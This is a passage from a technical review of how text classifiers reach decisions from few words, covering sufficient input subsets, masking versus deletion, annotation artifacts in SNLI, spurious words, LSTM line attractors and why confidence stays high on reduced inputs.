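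This is weaker than the second criterion, which rules out *every* smaller sufficient set inside the subset. The search only tests sets one word smaller than its current one. In a subset of three words, it could miss a word that is sufficient alone but not when combined with either of the other two. It could also miss a shorter set elsewhere in the text if it masked one of that set's words early on.

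The second proposition guarantees that masking the entire collection takes the output below the threshold, provided that some words lie outside the collection. But words outside the collection can also be responsible for the decision, contrary to what Carter and colleagues infer. Suppose a review contains "amazing", "aroma" and "smell", and "amazing" with either noun is enough to reach the threshold. The search returns "amazing" with one of the nouns. The other noun then can't appear in any subset, because subsets can't share words and it can't reach the threshold without "amazing", even though the network responds to both nouns in the same way.

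The method returns nothing when the fully masked text already passes the threshold. Carter and colleagues regard such a decision as a default that no particular word explains. Longpre and colleagues found a similar case in which systems still gave the same answer after every word of the question was deleted.

### Masking compared with deletion

A mask should carry no information, but most networks have no natural vector for "no information". Carter and colleagues use the mean embedding, the average of the embeddings of all words in the vocabulary. To test it, they replaced a random word in a random beer review with the mean embedding, and repeated this 10,000 times. The predicted rating changed by −0.0007 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.013. Substituting a random word gave almost the same average and a slightly larger standard deviation of 0.018. They rejected an all-zero vector,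 the network's padding symbol and plain deletion because all three changed the predictions more.

This is reasonable evidence about masking one word. But a sufficient input subset often leaves about 96% of the review masked, and the one-word test doesn't measure how an LSTM reacts to a hundred average vectors in a row. Even a fully masked text may not get a neutral prediction. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) trains a second network to produce masks for a classifier. Its method requires the classifier to give all labels roughly equal probabilities when the input is blank or completely masked, and a transformer that averages over all its tokens did not meet this condition.

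Masking and deletion also affect a recurrent network differently, because masked words still take up steps. Suppose two important words are forty positions apart and the forget gate stays at 0.9. If the words between them are masked, about 1.5% of the earlier word's contribution is left when the LSTM reaches the later one. If they are deleted, 90% is left. But deletion creates new phrases, turning "not worth the time" into "worth the time", while masking at least leaves a gap where "not" was. DrQA received "did" as a one-word question. Masking the other six words instead of deleting them would have kept the question seven words long, and DrQA might well have answered it differently.

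### Beer reviews

Carter and colleagues trained separate LSTM networks to predict ratings for a beer's aroma, appearance and palate (how it feels in the mouth). Each network has two LSTM layers that read only forwards, and it outputs a single rating between 0 and 1. An aroma rating of 0.85 means that the beer is predicted to smell very good, not that the network is 85% sure. The aroma network was trained on 70,000 reviews, and its predictions on 7,000 new ones had a correlation of 0.756 with the reviewers' ratings. The search for subsets of words covered reviews with a predicted rating of at least 0.85 and, in reverse, those with 0.45 or less.

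The median subset for aroma contained 3.9% of the review, or about six words out of 150. Most reviews had only one or two subsets.

Would ordinary attribution scores have picked words that work equally well? Carter and colleagues ranked the words of each review by integrated gradients, by LIME and by single-word masking, which is the change in the predicted rating when a mask replaces one word alone. They then kept only as many top-ranked words as the subsets contained. These selections often fell well short of the threshold. Next, they kept adding words in order of rank until the prediction did reach it. The table gives the resulting lengths as a share of the review, with the median first and the longest second:

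| Words chosen by | Aroma | Appearance | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient input subsets | 3.9%, 17.3% | 2.6%, 10.6% | 2.4%, 13.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7%, 89.7% | 3.7%, 89.3% | 3.2%, 56.1% |
| LIME | 7.2%, 84.0% | 3.7%, 98.2% | 3.0%, 57.0% |
| Single-word masking | 5.1%, 18.3% | 3.0%, 14.9% | 2.8%, 11.8% |

Integrated gradients and LIME typically selected about twice as many words as the full search for aroma, but only a quarter to a third more for palate. In the worst cases, they had to select most of the review. Single-word masking did nearly as well as the full search, and its longest selection for palate was shorter than the full search's.

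The comparison favours the subsets, because backward selection uses thousands of runs to search directly for the property being measured. Integrated gradients was also at a disadvantage, because Carter and colleagues turned its output into word scores by adding up absolute values. A word that counts strongly against a good rating therefore ranks as high as one that counts strongly for it. Adding words that count against the rating would push the prediction away from the threshold, which may explain some of the very long selections.

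A word can also belong to a subset but matter little in the full review. Masking a single word of an aroma subset, and leaving the rest of the review in place, changed the predicted rating by a median of only 0.011, presumably because other words supported the same rating. The median for words outside the subsets was still far smaller, close to zero. Bharti et al. (2025), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, treat sufficiency and necessity as two ends of one scale, and report that explanations along it can uncover important features that would otherwise be missed.

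### Sentences that people chose

In 994 beer reviews, people had marked the sentences that describe the aroma. For reviews where both the true and the predicted rating passed the threshold, Carter and colleagues masked everything except those sentences and measured how much the predicted rating changed. The rating stayed at about 0.90 in one review and fell from 0.93 to 0.62 in another. The results varied widely, and the marked sentences alone were often not enough to sustain the prediction.

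The marked sentences tended to sustain the rating better when they contained more of the network's own subsets, with a correlation of 0.491. Some correlation is almost inevitable, because sentences that contain a whole sufficient subset will probably keep the rating high. More surprisingly, differences in overlap account for only about a quarter of the variation. One possible reason is that the other words in a marked sentence can pull the rating down.

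Words outside the aroma sentences can be useful evidence about aroma. Someone who calls a beer one of the best ever brewed probably liked its smell, and a network trained on ratings can learn this. A network can also rely on the aroma sentence and still predict the wrong rating. *Shared Interest* (2021) describes a review with a predicted rating of 0.3 and a true rating of 0.6. The important words for the prediction were "vague" and "odor", both in the aroma sentence, which also mentioned caramel malt and noble hops.

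### Many of the subsets make sense

The subsets that Carter and colleagues print for a good aroma include "smell amazing wonderful", "grapefruit mango pineapple" and "creme brulee brulee". Those for a bad aroma include "awful", "rancid horrid" and "skunky taste". Anyone could guess the rating from these words, which look nothing like "did" or "Who the defeat the". A few subsets are more doubtful, such as "budweiser rice", which describes a kind of beer that many reviewers look down on, and not a smell.

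Carter and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in windows of three words and keeps only the strongest match for each pattern. It predicted aroma almost as well as the LSTM, with a correlation of 0.741, but its subsets were more often general praise. All 56 occurrences of the subset "delicious" and all 23 of "very nice" came from the convolutional network, while 70% of a small group of subsets around "complex aroma" came from the LSTM. The LSTM also produced some general praise, including 21% of a large group that contained "great" and "amazing". On this evidence, the recurrent network was better than the convolutional one at distinguishing praise for the smell from praise for the beer.

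Scattered words can still mislead a reader who does not see the words between them. "Good" means something different after "not", so *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) favours connected stretches of text. But a network may in fact rely on scattered words, and then a connected phrase would be a plausible explanation but not a faithful one.

### Why the subsets fail on another network

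Subsets from the LSTM usually did not reach the threshold on the convolutional network, and vice versa. By contrast, the reduced SNLI inputs of Feng and colleagues kept their label on a second network 81.3% of the time.

Part of the difference must come from the threshold. A subset that scores 0.86 on one network and 0.80 on the other counts as a failure, although both ratings are favourable. The search also removes every word it can, which leaves little margin for a network with slightly different weights. A reduced SNLI input, by contrast, only has to keep one label scoring higher than the other two. The second SNLI network also received the whole premise, while the second beer network received only a few words.

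The masks themselves may also affect the result. An LSTM updates its memory at every masked position, so a long row of masks can change its output. In the convolutional network, a long row of masks produces the same match repeatedly, but only the strongest match counts, so the repeats have no further effect.

Later work on images suggests that the threshold is not the whole explanation. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) masked 95% of the pixels in small photographs from ten classes. One network still classified the photographs with 94.8% accuracy from the pixels that backward selection had kept. A second network of the same design, trained separately, reached only 25.8% from the same pixels, even though it only had to pick the right class. But an image has far more pixels than a review has words, so a search has more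 chances to find combinations that work on only one network. Running input reduction and the masking search on the same two text classifiers would be a more direct test.

Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. Four people shown such pixels, 5% of each image, named the right class 19.2% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Yet new networks trained on only such pixels were almost as accurate as networks trained on whole images, even when a network of a different design had selected the pixels. Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels contain real regularities of the dataset. This may not follow, because the first network's prediction determined which pixels were kept, in the test images too, so the pattern of kept pixels could have passed on that prediction.

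### Transformers

In *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022), Li, Zhang and colleagues applied masking and sufficient input subsets to BERT, GPT and XLNet. With 80% of the text masked, BERT kept more than 90% of its performance on tasks such as code search. But they trained the models on the reduced texts, so the result shows how much information the remaining text holds. A model trained on full texts might use quite different words.

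Bassan and colleagues ran the original search on ordinary BERT classifiers, using BERT's own mask token as the mask. This token appears throughout BERT's pretraining, so it is a less unusual input than an average vector. The subsets averaged 22.57% of the text for film reviews and 12.74% for SNLI. They preserved the label for 97.89% of the reviews but only 49.29% of the SNLI pairs. The SNLI result is odd because the search only returns subsets that reach its threshold. With the same mask and a threshold above one half, every subset should preserve the label, so the search and the test probably differed in some setting.

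Bassan and colleagues propose training a network to mark a subset of words sufficient for each prediction. On SNLI, the marked words preserved the label 95.88% of the time, but they made up 39% of the text. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The method is useful for training a new classifier but cannot explain an existing one.

They also tried filling the gaps with random words instead of masks, which is a stricter test because a random word may contradict the ones that remain. In one negative film review, words such as "don't" and "off" were enough with masks, but with random words the network marked longer phrases such as "really hard" and "wandering off the tv". According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), theoretical work has moved towards definitions of this kind, which require the remaining words to preserve the prediction with at least a chosen probability. To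 pass such a test, "amazing aroma" would have to outweigh an occasional "not" or "awful" in the gaps.

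## How a few tokens come to decide a prediction

Some of the words that survive reduction or masking are good reasons for the label, such as "amazing aroma" for a high aroma rating, but others are not, such as "dancing" for a contradiction when the people in the premise are dancing. A recurrent classifier learns to use both kinds because training reinforces whatever predicts the label in the training data.

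### Clues in the training data

To build SNLI, crowdworkers read a premise taken from a photo caption and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues tested whether the workers' habits revealed the labels. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in a text, on the hypotheses without the premises. It labeled 67.0% of the test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for a baseline that always chooses the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, fastText reached 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

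Gururangan and colleagues call such clues annotation artifacts. To find them, they scored each pairing of a word $w$ with a label $c$ by pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

The score is zero when the word is no more common with that label than chance would make it. These are some of the words that stood out in SNLI, MultiNLI or both:

| Label | Words | Likely habit |
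|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, some | replacing a detail with something more general |
| Neutral | tall, sad, popular, because | adding a detail or reason that the premise doesn't mention |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, sleeping, cat | denying something, or naming something incompatible |

The instructions for SNLI probably encouraged some of this. Their sample premise was "Two dogs are running through a field", and the sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors". "Cat" presumably appears because so many of the photographs show dogs. Even the most informative words are fairly rare, so fastText must have used many different clues. A classifier could also use length, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least twelve tokens are neutral.

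A network may not use a clue that is present in the data, so Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into "easy" examples, which fastText had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. Three networks that read both sentences scored 92% to 93% on the easy examples and 69% to 73% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that the networks use the clues, although the hard examples may be harder for other reasons too.

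Gururangan and colleagues go further and attribute most of the networks' success to the easy examples. For the Decomposable Attention Model, those examples supply about 73% of the correct answers, but they also make up 67% of the test set. The model also scores 69% on examples where the clues mostly fail, which is far above chance, so it must gain something from comparing the two sentences.

### Why training rewards any predictive word

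A classifier trained by maximum likelihood adjusts its weights to make the correct labels of the training texts as probable as possible. The effect is easiest to see in logistic regression, which adds up one weight per word and turns the sum into a probability. Let $y_d$ be 1 if review $d$ is negative and 0 if it is positive, and let $p_d$ be the predicted probability of "negative". The slope of the log-likelihood $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the weight $\theta_w$ of word $w$ is

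$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_w} = \sum_{d \text{ containing } w} (y_d - p_d)$$

Suppose "free" occurs in 100 book reviews, 70 of them negative, and the classifier starts by giving each review a 0.5 probability of being negative. The sum in the formula is 70 × 0.5 − 30 × 0.5 = 20, so training pushes the weight of "free" towards "negative", whatever the word means. It stops pushing when the average predicted probability over those reviews reaches 0.70.

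The weight a word gets depends on the other words. If "boring" and "dull" already bring the average prediction to 0.70, the differences between label and prediction sum to zero and "free" gets no weight. Spurious words gain weight when the better evidence explains only part of the pattern. An LSTM has no single weight per word, but training uses the same differences to adjust its weights.

The example of "free" comes from *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020). In the paper's Amazon Kindle reviews, the word was frequent in complaints such as "This was a free book that sounded boring to me", and logistic regression gave it a weight of −1.41, which counts towards a negative prediction. In the film reviews, "movie" went with low ratings and "film" with high ones. The classifier got "Really good movie"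 wrong because the weight of −0.236 for "movie" slightly outweighed the 0.231 for "good".

### Reviews with the verdict reversed

If a classifier relies on words like "free", it should make more mistakes when someone reverses a review's verdict by changing a few other words. Wang and Culotta tested this on three datasets. The first used 488 full film reviews from a test set, which crowdworkers had reversed with as few changes as possible for an earlier study by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton. For the second, Wang and Culotta split the film reviews into sentences, kept those with a strongly predictive word, and gave each sentence the label of its review. In a check of 500 sentences, 96.8% of these labels were correct. For the third, they themselves edited 500 sentences from Kindle reviews.

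| Test set | LSTM, original | LSTM, edited | Logistic regression, original | Logistic regression, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full film reviews | 81.1% | 70.0% | 81.6% | 61.5% |
| Film review sentences | 74.1% | 65.6% | 71.1% | 60.5% |
| Kindle sentences | 90.8% | 64.2% | 88.8% | 51.4% |

The LSTM lost accuracy on all three, though less than logistic regression did. But it clearly responded to the edits. A classifier that ignored them would repeat its old answers, so an accuracy of 81.1% on the original reviews would become 18.9% on the reversed ones. The LSTM scored 70.0% on the reversed reviews, so it must have switched from one correct answer to the other on at least 51% of the full reviews. The same calculation gives at least 55% for the Kindle sentences.

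The LSTM may make the remaining errors because it relies on spurious words, or because it could not learn the words that the editors put in from only 1,707 full reviews. A light edit can also leave much of the original praise or criticism in place.

Wang and Culotta's proposed remedy is better evidence of the cause. They replaced the words that determine a sentence's label with antonyms, reversed the label and added the result to the training data. "This was a free book that sounded interesting to me" became a positive example, which made "free" less predictive of the negative label. When the words to swap were picked by hand, the LSTM's accuracy on the edited Kindle sentences rose from 64.2% to 84.0%, while its accuracy on the original ones fell from 90.8% to 86.4%. This is what we would expect if the LSTM had been using words that help only on unedited text, although it may also have learned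 more about the antonyms from the extra examples.

Ordinary regularisation, which penalises large weights, is no substitute. In logistic regression, the best penalty setting raised accuracy on the edited Kindle sentences from 51.4% to only 53.4%.

### A running verdict in the hidden state

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained LSTMs and three other kinds of recurrent network to label reviews as positive or negative, then followed the hidden state as it changed from word to word. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden state.

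They also looked for fixed points, states that the network keeps when the input is zero. If $F$ is one step of the network, a fixed point $h^*$ satisfies

$$h^* \approx F(h^*, 0)$$

A numerical search found about 500 approximate fixed points, spread along a nearly straight line. One end of the line corresponds to "positive" and the other to "negative". A state away from the line returns to it within a few steps, while a state on the line stays roughly where it is. This arrangement, called a line attractor, lets the network store its running prediction as a position on the line.

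Near a fixed point, a linear approximation shows what each word does to that position. Let $J^{\text{rec}}$ and $J^{\text{inp}}$ contain the derivatives of $F$ with respect to the previous state and the current word. A word $x$ that comes $k$ steps before the end then changes the final state by approximately

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k \, r_a \, (\ell_a^\top J^{\text{inp}} x)$$

Each term describes one pattern of activity. The number in brackets is how strongly the word excites the pattern, $\lambda_a^k$ is how much of the pattern remains after $k$ steps, and $r_a$ is the direction the pattern moves the state. The slowest pattern took about 1,000 words to fade to 37% of its strength, and the next two took about 100 each. Yelp reviews average about 175 words, so by the end of a typical review, the first word would keep about 84% of its effect on the slowest pattern and 17% on the next two.

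The slowest pattern moves the state along the line. Positive words push it one way and negative words the other, while neutral words hardly move it. Here is an example with ten words and invented numbers, where the position is the score for "positive" minus the score for "negative":

| Word | Push | Position |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| soup | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| was | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| delicious | 2.0 | 2.1 |
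| but | −0.2 | 1.9 |
| our | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| waiter | −0.1 | 1.8 |
| was | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| very | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| rude | −1.5 | 0.4 |

The network predicts "positive" with a confidence of 0.60. Input reduction would delete "rude" first, which raises the confidence to 0.87, and could continue until only "delicious" is left, with a confidence of 0.88. The deleted words were either neutral or evidence for "negative", so a one-word review can get a more confident prediction than the full review even when the network is behaving normally.

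Pure addition ignores word order, so it can't explain how a network handles "not bad". Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect a further mechanism for negation because the gated networks did a few points better than a bag-of-words classifier, which also ignores order. Their figures support this mainly for Yelp, where the LSTM scored 95.05% and the bag of words 93.37%. On the IMDB film reviews the LSTM did worse, at 86.93% against 88.53%. Word order evidently added little on these datasets. The linear approximation of the network is also rough. Its error is about 10% at each step and builds up over a review, so it classifies much less accurately than the LSTM.

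A follow-up, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), studied negation in an artificial task where "not" affects the next four words and "extremely" affects only the next one. The trained network had a line attractor and faster-fading patterns linked to the two modifiers. A line is not enough for more than two labels. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), the stored states then form a simplex (a triangle for three labels).

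### What a list of phrases misses

If a few words do most of the work, a list of telling phrases should reproduce many of the network's decisions. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, extracted such lists from LSTMs. They began by rewriting the exponentiated score of label $i$ as a product with one factor per word:

$$\exp(W_i h_T) = \prod_{j=1}^{T} \exp\big(W_i (o_T \odot (\tanh c_j - \tanh c_{j-1}))\big)$$

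A word with a factor of 1 leaves the score unchanged, and a word with a factor of 1.1 multiplies the exponentiated score by 1.1. A second version also accounts for how much later forget gates shrink each word's contribution. Murdoch and Szlam collected runs of words with high factors and ranked them by how strongly, on average, they favoured one label over the other. Their simple classifier goes down the ranked list and returns the label of the first phrase that occurs in the review.

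The phrases make sense, with examples such as "worst customer service ever" and "hidden gem" for Yelp, and "waste of time" and "surprisingly funny" for film reviews. With the second version of the scores, phrase matching labelled 86.5% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 95.3% for the LSTM. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, it scored 76.2% and the LSTM 87.3%. These accuracies don't directly measure how often phrase matching agreed with the LSTM, but they imply that the two agreed on between 82% and 91% of the Yelp reviews.

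Phrase matching labelled a negative review as positive because it contained "witty dialogue", although the review went on to complain about how the film treated that dialogue. It labelled another review, which called a film a "big, gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess", as negative because of the last word. The LSTM got both right. A running total of positive and negative words could well get the second right too, because three strong words of praise precede "mess". Getting the first right requires some grasp of how the phrases relate, or at least more weight on the complaints. So part of phrase matching's shortfall probably comes from stopping at the first match, and that part doesn't prove that the LSTM understands complicated sentences.

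### The sentiment neuron and the last word

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) reported that a single LSTM unit, known as the sentiment neuron, predicted sentiment very well. The LSTM had learned to generate text from over 82 million Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels.

Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much sentiment classification depends on the sentiment neuron. They trained a logistic regression classifier on the LSTM's final state and measured its accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. It scored 91.76% with all the units, 88.52% with the sentiment neuron alone and 91.87% with every unit except the sentiment neuron. A hundred units chosen at random usually did better than the sentiment neuron alone. The neuron therefore summarizes the sentiment well, but the other units hold much the same information.

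Donnelly and Roegiest then added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test review. Accuracy fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, about what a classifier would score by calling every review positive. Adding "Terrible" instead lowered accuracy to 72.16%. When they trained the classifier on the average of the states at all positions instead of the final state, neither word lowered accuracy. On the much longer IMDB reviews, adding one "Wonderful" hardly changed accuracy, but adding ten lowered it to 50.30%.

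They conclude that the end of a text has undue influence on the final state. This may be true, but the experiment has no control with "Wonderful" at the beginning. A state that simply added up the words would also change a lot after one very positive word in a short review, wherever it appeared. Averaging the states would protect against this change too, because a word at the end affects only the last of them. How quickly the influence of earlier words fades also depends on the network, and one trained to generate text is more likely to favour recent words than one trained to judge whole reviews.

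### Good reasons and spurious ones

The word "delighted" is a good reason for a classifier to label a review positive, since it would express the reviewer's opinion in almost any review. "Free" predicts a negative review only as long as people who got a book for free tend to complain about it. Wang and Culotta call a word causal if one would expect it to determine the label, all else being equal. Their two student annotators agreed on 96% of the words they judged, so the distinction between causal words and others is fairly clear for sentiment.

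The line attractor is evidence that a few words dominate, but not that they are the right ones. Maheswaranathan and colleagues chose their positive and negative words by their weights in a bag-of-words classifier trained on the reviews. That method would count "free" as a negative word in the Kindle data, and an LSTM could add it to its running estimate of sentiment just as it would add "boring". Murdoch and Szlam's phrases are better evidence of legitimate sparsity, because readers can see that "worst customer service ever" is a good reason to predict "negative".

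The edited reviews are the strongest evidence here that LSTMs rely on spurious words, because the editors changed the words that justified each label and left most of the others alone. But a fall in accuracy doesn't show which words caused it. To test whether a model relies on "free", one would have to replace that word with "new" and keep the rest of the review the same.

In SNLI, a word such as "animal" in the hypothesis is good evidence for entailment if the premise mentions a dog, but relying on it is spurious if the network would give the same label whatever the premise. One could test this by keeping the hypothesis fixed and changing the premise, but input reduction on SNLI kept the premise fixed and removed words from the hypothesis.

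### Shortcuts in pretrained models

Pretrained transformers start with much more knowledge of language than an LSTM trained on a few thousand reviews. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found a single sentiment direction and units that seem to adjust it for context, including one that responds to negative words after a contraction of "not".

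Pretraining doesn't prevent shortcuts when there are very few labelled examples. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (*Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning*, 2022) trained BERT and the related model RoBERTa on small fractions of several datasets. Before this training, BERT labelled nearly every IMDB review positive. Training on nine labelled reviews raised its accuracy from 49.73% to 60.31%, but the words with the highest attribution scores for "negative" were common ones unrelated to sentiment. With about 100 reviews, accuracy reached 84.71%, and "bad", "worst" and "boring" were among the top words.

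This evidence itself depends on an attribution method, sampling Shapley, which averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words. Chen and colleagues checked the method by deleting the top-scoring words, but they did this on models trained with 1% of the data, not on the model trained with nine reviews. Their statistic for linking words to labels also favours common words, because it multiplies by frequency. The finding is still plausible, since a model that is right only 60% of the time can't have learned much about sentiment. A direct test would be to delete the common words and see whether the nine-review model changes its answers.

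Chen and colleagues also infer that the models predict entailment when the two sentences share words. Shared words are a real clue in SNLI, where Gururangan and colleagues found that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailments but only 0.2% of other pairs. But Chen and colleagues compared the top-scoring words with those in the training data, which doesn't measure whether the two sentences shared them. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) studied word overlap directly and found that larger pretrained models relied on it less, and that longer training on the task sometimes reduced this reliance too.

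Language models can also put such clues into new datasets. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) used language models instead of crowdworkers to write the hypotheses. A BERT classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses alone scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on the examples written by GPT-4. GPT-4's hypotheses apparently contain the same clues as the crowdworkers', perhaps in a stronger form. These scores don't measure whether GPT-4 uses the clues when it labels a pair itself.

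The clues in SNLI still matter to people who train classifiers on it. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reduces the influence of training examples that a hypothesis-only model finds easy. The words that mark a contradiction again include "nobody", "no" and "never". Accuracy on SNLI was 0.20 percentage points lower without this adjustment. A difference this small is weak evidence either way, because SNLI's test set contains the same clues and a model can score better by using them. These experiments also don't establish whether the large language models of 2026 take such shortcuts. A model that scores well on SNLI might be comparing the sentences or recognising the crowdworkers' habits, and the only way to tell is to change the premise.

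## Why confidence stays high on meaningless inputs

Spurious patterns in the training data can explain which label a fragment gets, but they don't fully explain the network's high confidence in that label. A classifier could learn that the hypothesis "dancing" goes with contradiction slightly more often than with the other labels, and give contradiction a probability of 0.4, but BiMPM gave it 0.706. Feng and colleagues attribute the high confidence mainly to training, which does nothing to lower a network's confidence on meaningless text.

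### What training rewards

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are correct. If fewer are correct, it is overconfident.

Training minimises a loss, which for one example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct label. With two labels, if the correct one scores 2 points higher than the other, its probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.127. A lead of 4 points gives a probability of 0.982 and a loss of 0.018, and a lead of 8 gives 0.9997 and 0.0003. The loss never reaches zero, so widening the lead always reduces it slightly, even on an example the network already gets right.

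Mistakes normally limit how confident a network becomes. Suppose a network has a lead of 2 on each of ten reviews and is right about nine of them. Its total loss is 3.27. Doubling all the leads raises the loss to 4.18, because the one mistake adds much more to it. If the network had to use the same confidence for all ten, its loss would be lowest at 0.90, which is its accuracy. But a large network can learn to label nearly all its training examples correctly, which leaves very few mistakes to limit its confidence, even though it still makes mistakes on new texts. Feng and colleagues cite a 2017 finding by Guo and colleagues that, late in training, networks keep reducing their loss by making their probabilities more extreme, without getting any better on validation data.

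The training loss has no term for a question like "did", which does not resemble the training data. The weights that suit real questions also determine the output for "did", and a confident output there does not increase the loss. A softmax classifier can indicate uncertainty only by spreading probability evenly, and the networks that Feng and colleagues tested were not trained on any example where that was the right answer.

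### Rubbish examples

Researchers had already seen this behaviour in image classifiers. Feng and colleagues cite Goodfellow and colleagues, who observed in 2015 that these models sometimes classify pure noise with high confidence. They called such inputs, which a human would assign to no class, rubbish examples. They thought the cause was the surprisingly linear behaviour of neural networks. A linear score $w \cdot x$ keeps growing as $x$ moves in the direction of $w$, so the top class can lead the others by more on an input far from every real image than on any real image.

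That explanation fits reduced texts less well. The entries of an LSTM's hidden state stay between −1 and 1, so its scores can't grow without limit, and deleting words doesn't move the input far out in any direction. A simpler explanation is that deletion can raise confidence by removing words that count against the label. In the paired tasks, the passage or premise also remains and can suggest an answer. As with images, confidence measures how far one label leads the others, and a label can have a big lead even when the input contains little information.

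Feng and colleagues say that their reduced inputs meet the definition of rubbish examples, but only some of them do. "Did" meets it, with a confidence of 0.91. However, crowdworkers could still label most of the reduced contradictions correctly, and DrQA had lost most of its confidence by the end of the Broncos reduction. Unlike noise images, rubbish text can be very close to a valid input. Deleting the single word "Broncos" made that question unanswerable.

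An ordinary calibration test would miss this problem. DrQA answers exactly as many reduced questions correctly as full ones, because the search only accepts fragments that preserve its answer. Its confidence is only slightly lower on the fragments, so it appears about as well calibrated on them as on real questions. Detecting the problem requires comparing the model's confidence with the information left in the fragment, as in the experiments with crowdworkers.

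### Artifacts or the training objective?

Feng and colleagues attribute the strange reductions "primarily to the lack of accurate uncertainty estimates" in networks trained by maximum likelihood. They also acknowledge another possible cause, the clues that crowdworkers leave in datasets such as SNLI, and add that the images in VQA matter surprisingly little for training a model. In both datasets, they shortened the text that carries these clues.

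To test whether overfitting was the cause, Feng and colleagues saved a copy of DrQA after every pass through the training data and ran input reduction on each copy. If high confidence on fragments came from the late stage of training that Guo and colleagues describe, the early copies should have been less confident on them. Feng and colleagues report similar results on the earlier copies, without giving figures. They conclude that changing the length of training won't solve the problem and that networks need a new training objective.

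The test is evidence against late overfitting, but it doesn't rule out artifacts, because a network can learn an obvious clue in its first pass through the data. The weight of a word like "nobody" starts changing as soon as training begins. The test also used SQuAD, whereas the best-documented artifacts are in SNLI.

Some evidence suggests that the training data contributes to this confidence. A second network usually gave reduced SNLI hypotheses the same label as the first, and many SQuAD questions could lose every word without changing the answer. The training objective can't explain why two networks choose the same label for a fragment. They probably do because both learned the same regularities from the same examples.

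I think the two explanations mostly answer different questions.

Regularities in the data, or artifacts, determine which label a fragment gets, while the training objective does not prevent high confidence in that label. The best way to test the objective's role is to change it and keep the data the same, as Feng and colleagues did by fine-tuning. They did not try an equally direct test of the artifacts' role, which would be to remove the artifacts from the data and keep the objective the same.

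### Why rescaling the confidence does not help

The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling. After training, one divides all the scores by a constant $T$, chosen on held-out data so that confidence matches accuracy. (Feng and colleagues call this Platt scaling, which normally adds a constant as well.) With two labels and a lead of $z$ for the predicted one, the confidence becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

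With $T = 2$, a lead of 4 gives a confidence of 0.88 instead of 0.98.

Temperature scaling doesn't change which words input reduction removes when there are two labels. In each round, leave-one-out deletes the word whose removal leaves the highest confidence. At any temperature, confidence rises with the predicted label's logit lead over the other label, so the same word is deleted. The procedure stops when the lead turns negative, and dividing the lead by a positive temperature can't change its sign. Gradient × input also ranks the words in the same order, because the temperature multiplies the scores of all the words in a text by the same factor. The reduced input is therefore identical, but the model's confidence in it is lower.

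With three or more labels, changing $T$ can change which deletion leaves the highest confidence. Suppose one deletion leaves the predicted label 3 points ahead of both its rivals, and another leaves it 2 points ahead of one and 10 ahead of the other. At $T = 1$ the confidences are 0.91 and 0.88, so the first deletion leaves the higher confidence. At $T = 3$ they are 0.58 and 0.65, so the second does. The search might then end at a different fragment, but there is no reason to expect a more meaningful one. Changing $T$ does not change which label scores highest for a given text.

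Feng and colleagues give a slightly different reason. They argue that temperature scaling adjusts confidence across the whole dataset and so does not reduce overconfidence on specific inputs. It does lower the confidence on "did", but it also lowers the confidence on the full question, so it does not help the network distinguish the two.

The masking search of Carter and colleagues does depend on temperature, because it uses a confidence threshold. With two labels and a threshold of 0.9, the predicted label's logit must exceed the other's by 2.2 at $T = 1$ and by 4.4 at $T = 2$, so the subsets get longer. But raising the threshold to 0.988 at $T = 1$ would give exactly the same subsets.

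*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) reports the same limitation in language models. The study gave models varying amounts of evidence about a question and recorded the probability each model assigned to having enough to answer. For Kimi K2.6 on emergency hospital cases, Platt scaling cut the squared error of this probability from 0.219 to 0.124. But the score for how well the probability ranked cases the model would get right above those it would get wrong stayed at 0.686, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

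### Training a network to doubt fragments

Feng and colleagues instead fine-tuned the networks to be unsure about reduced inputs. They measured uncertainty by entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

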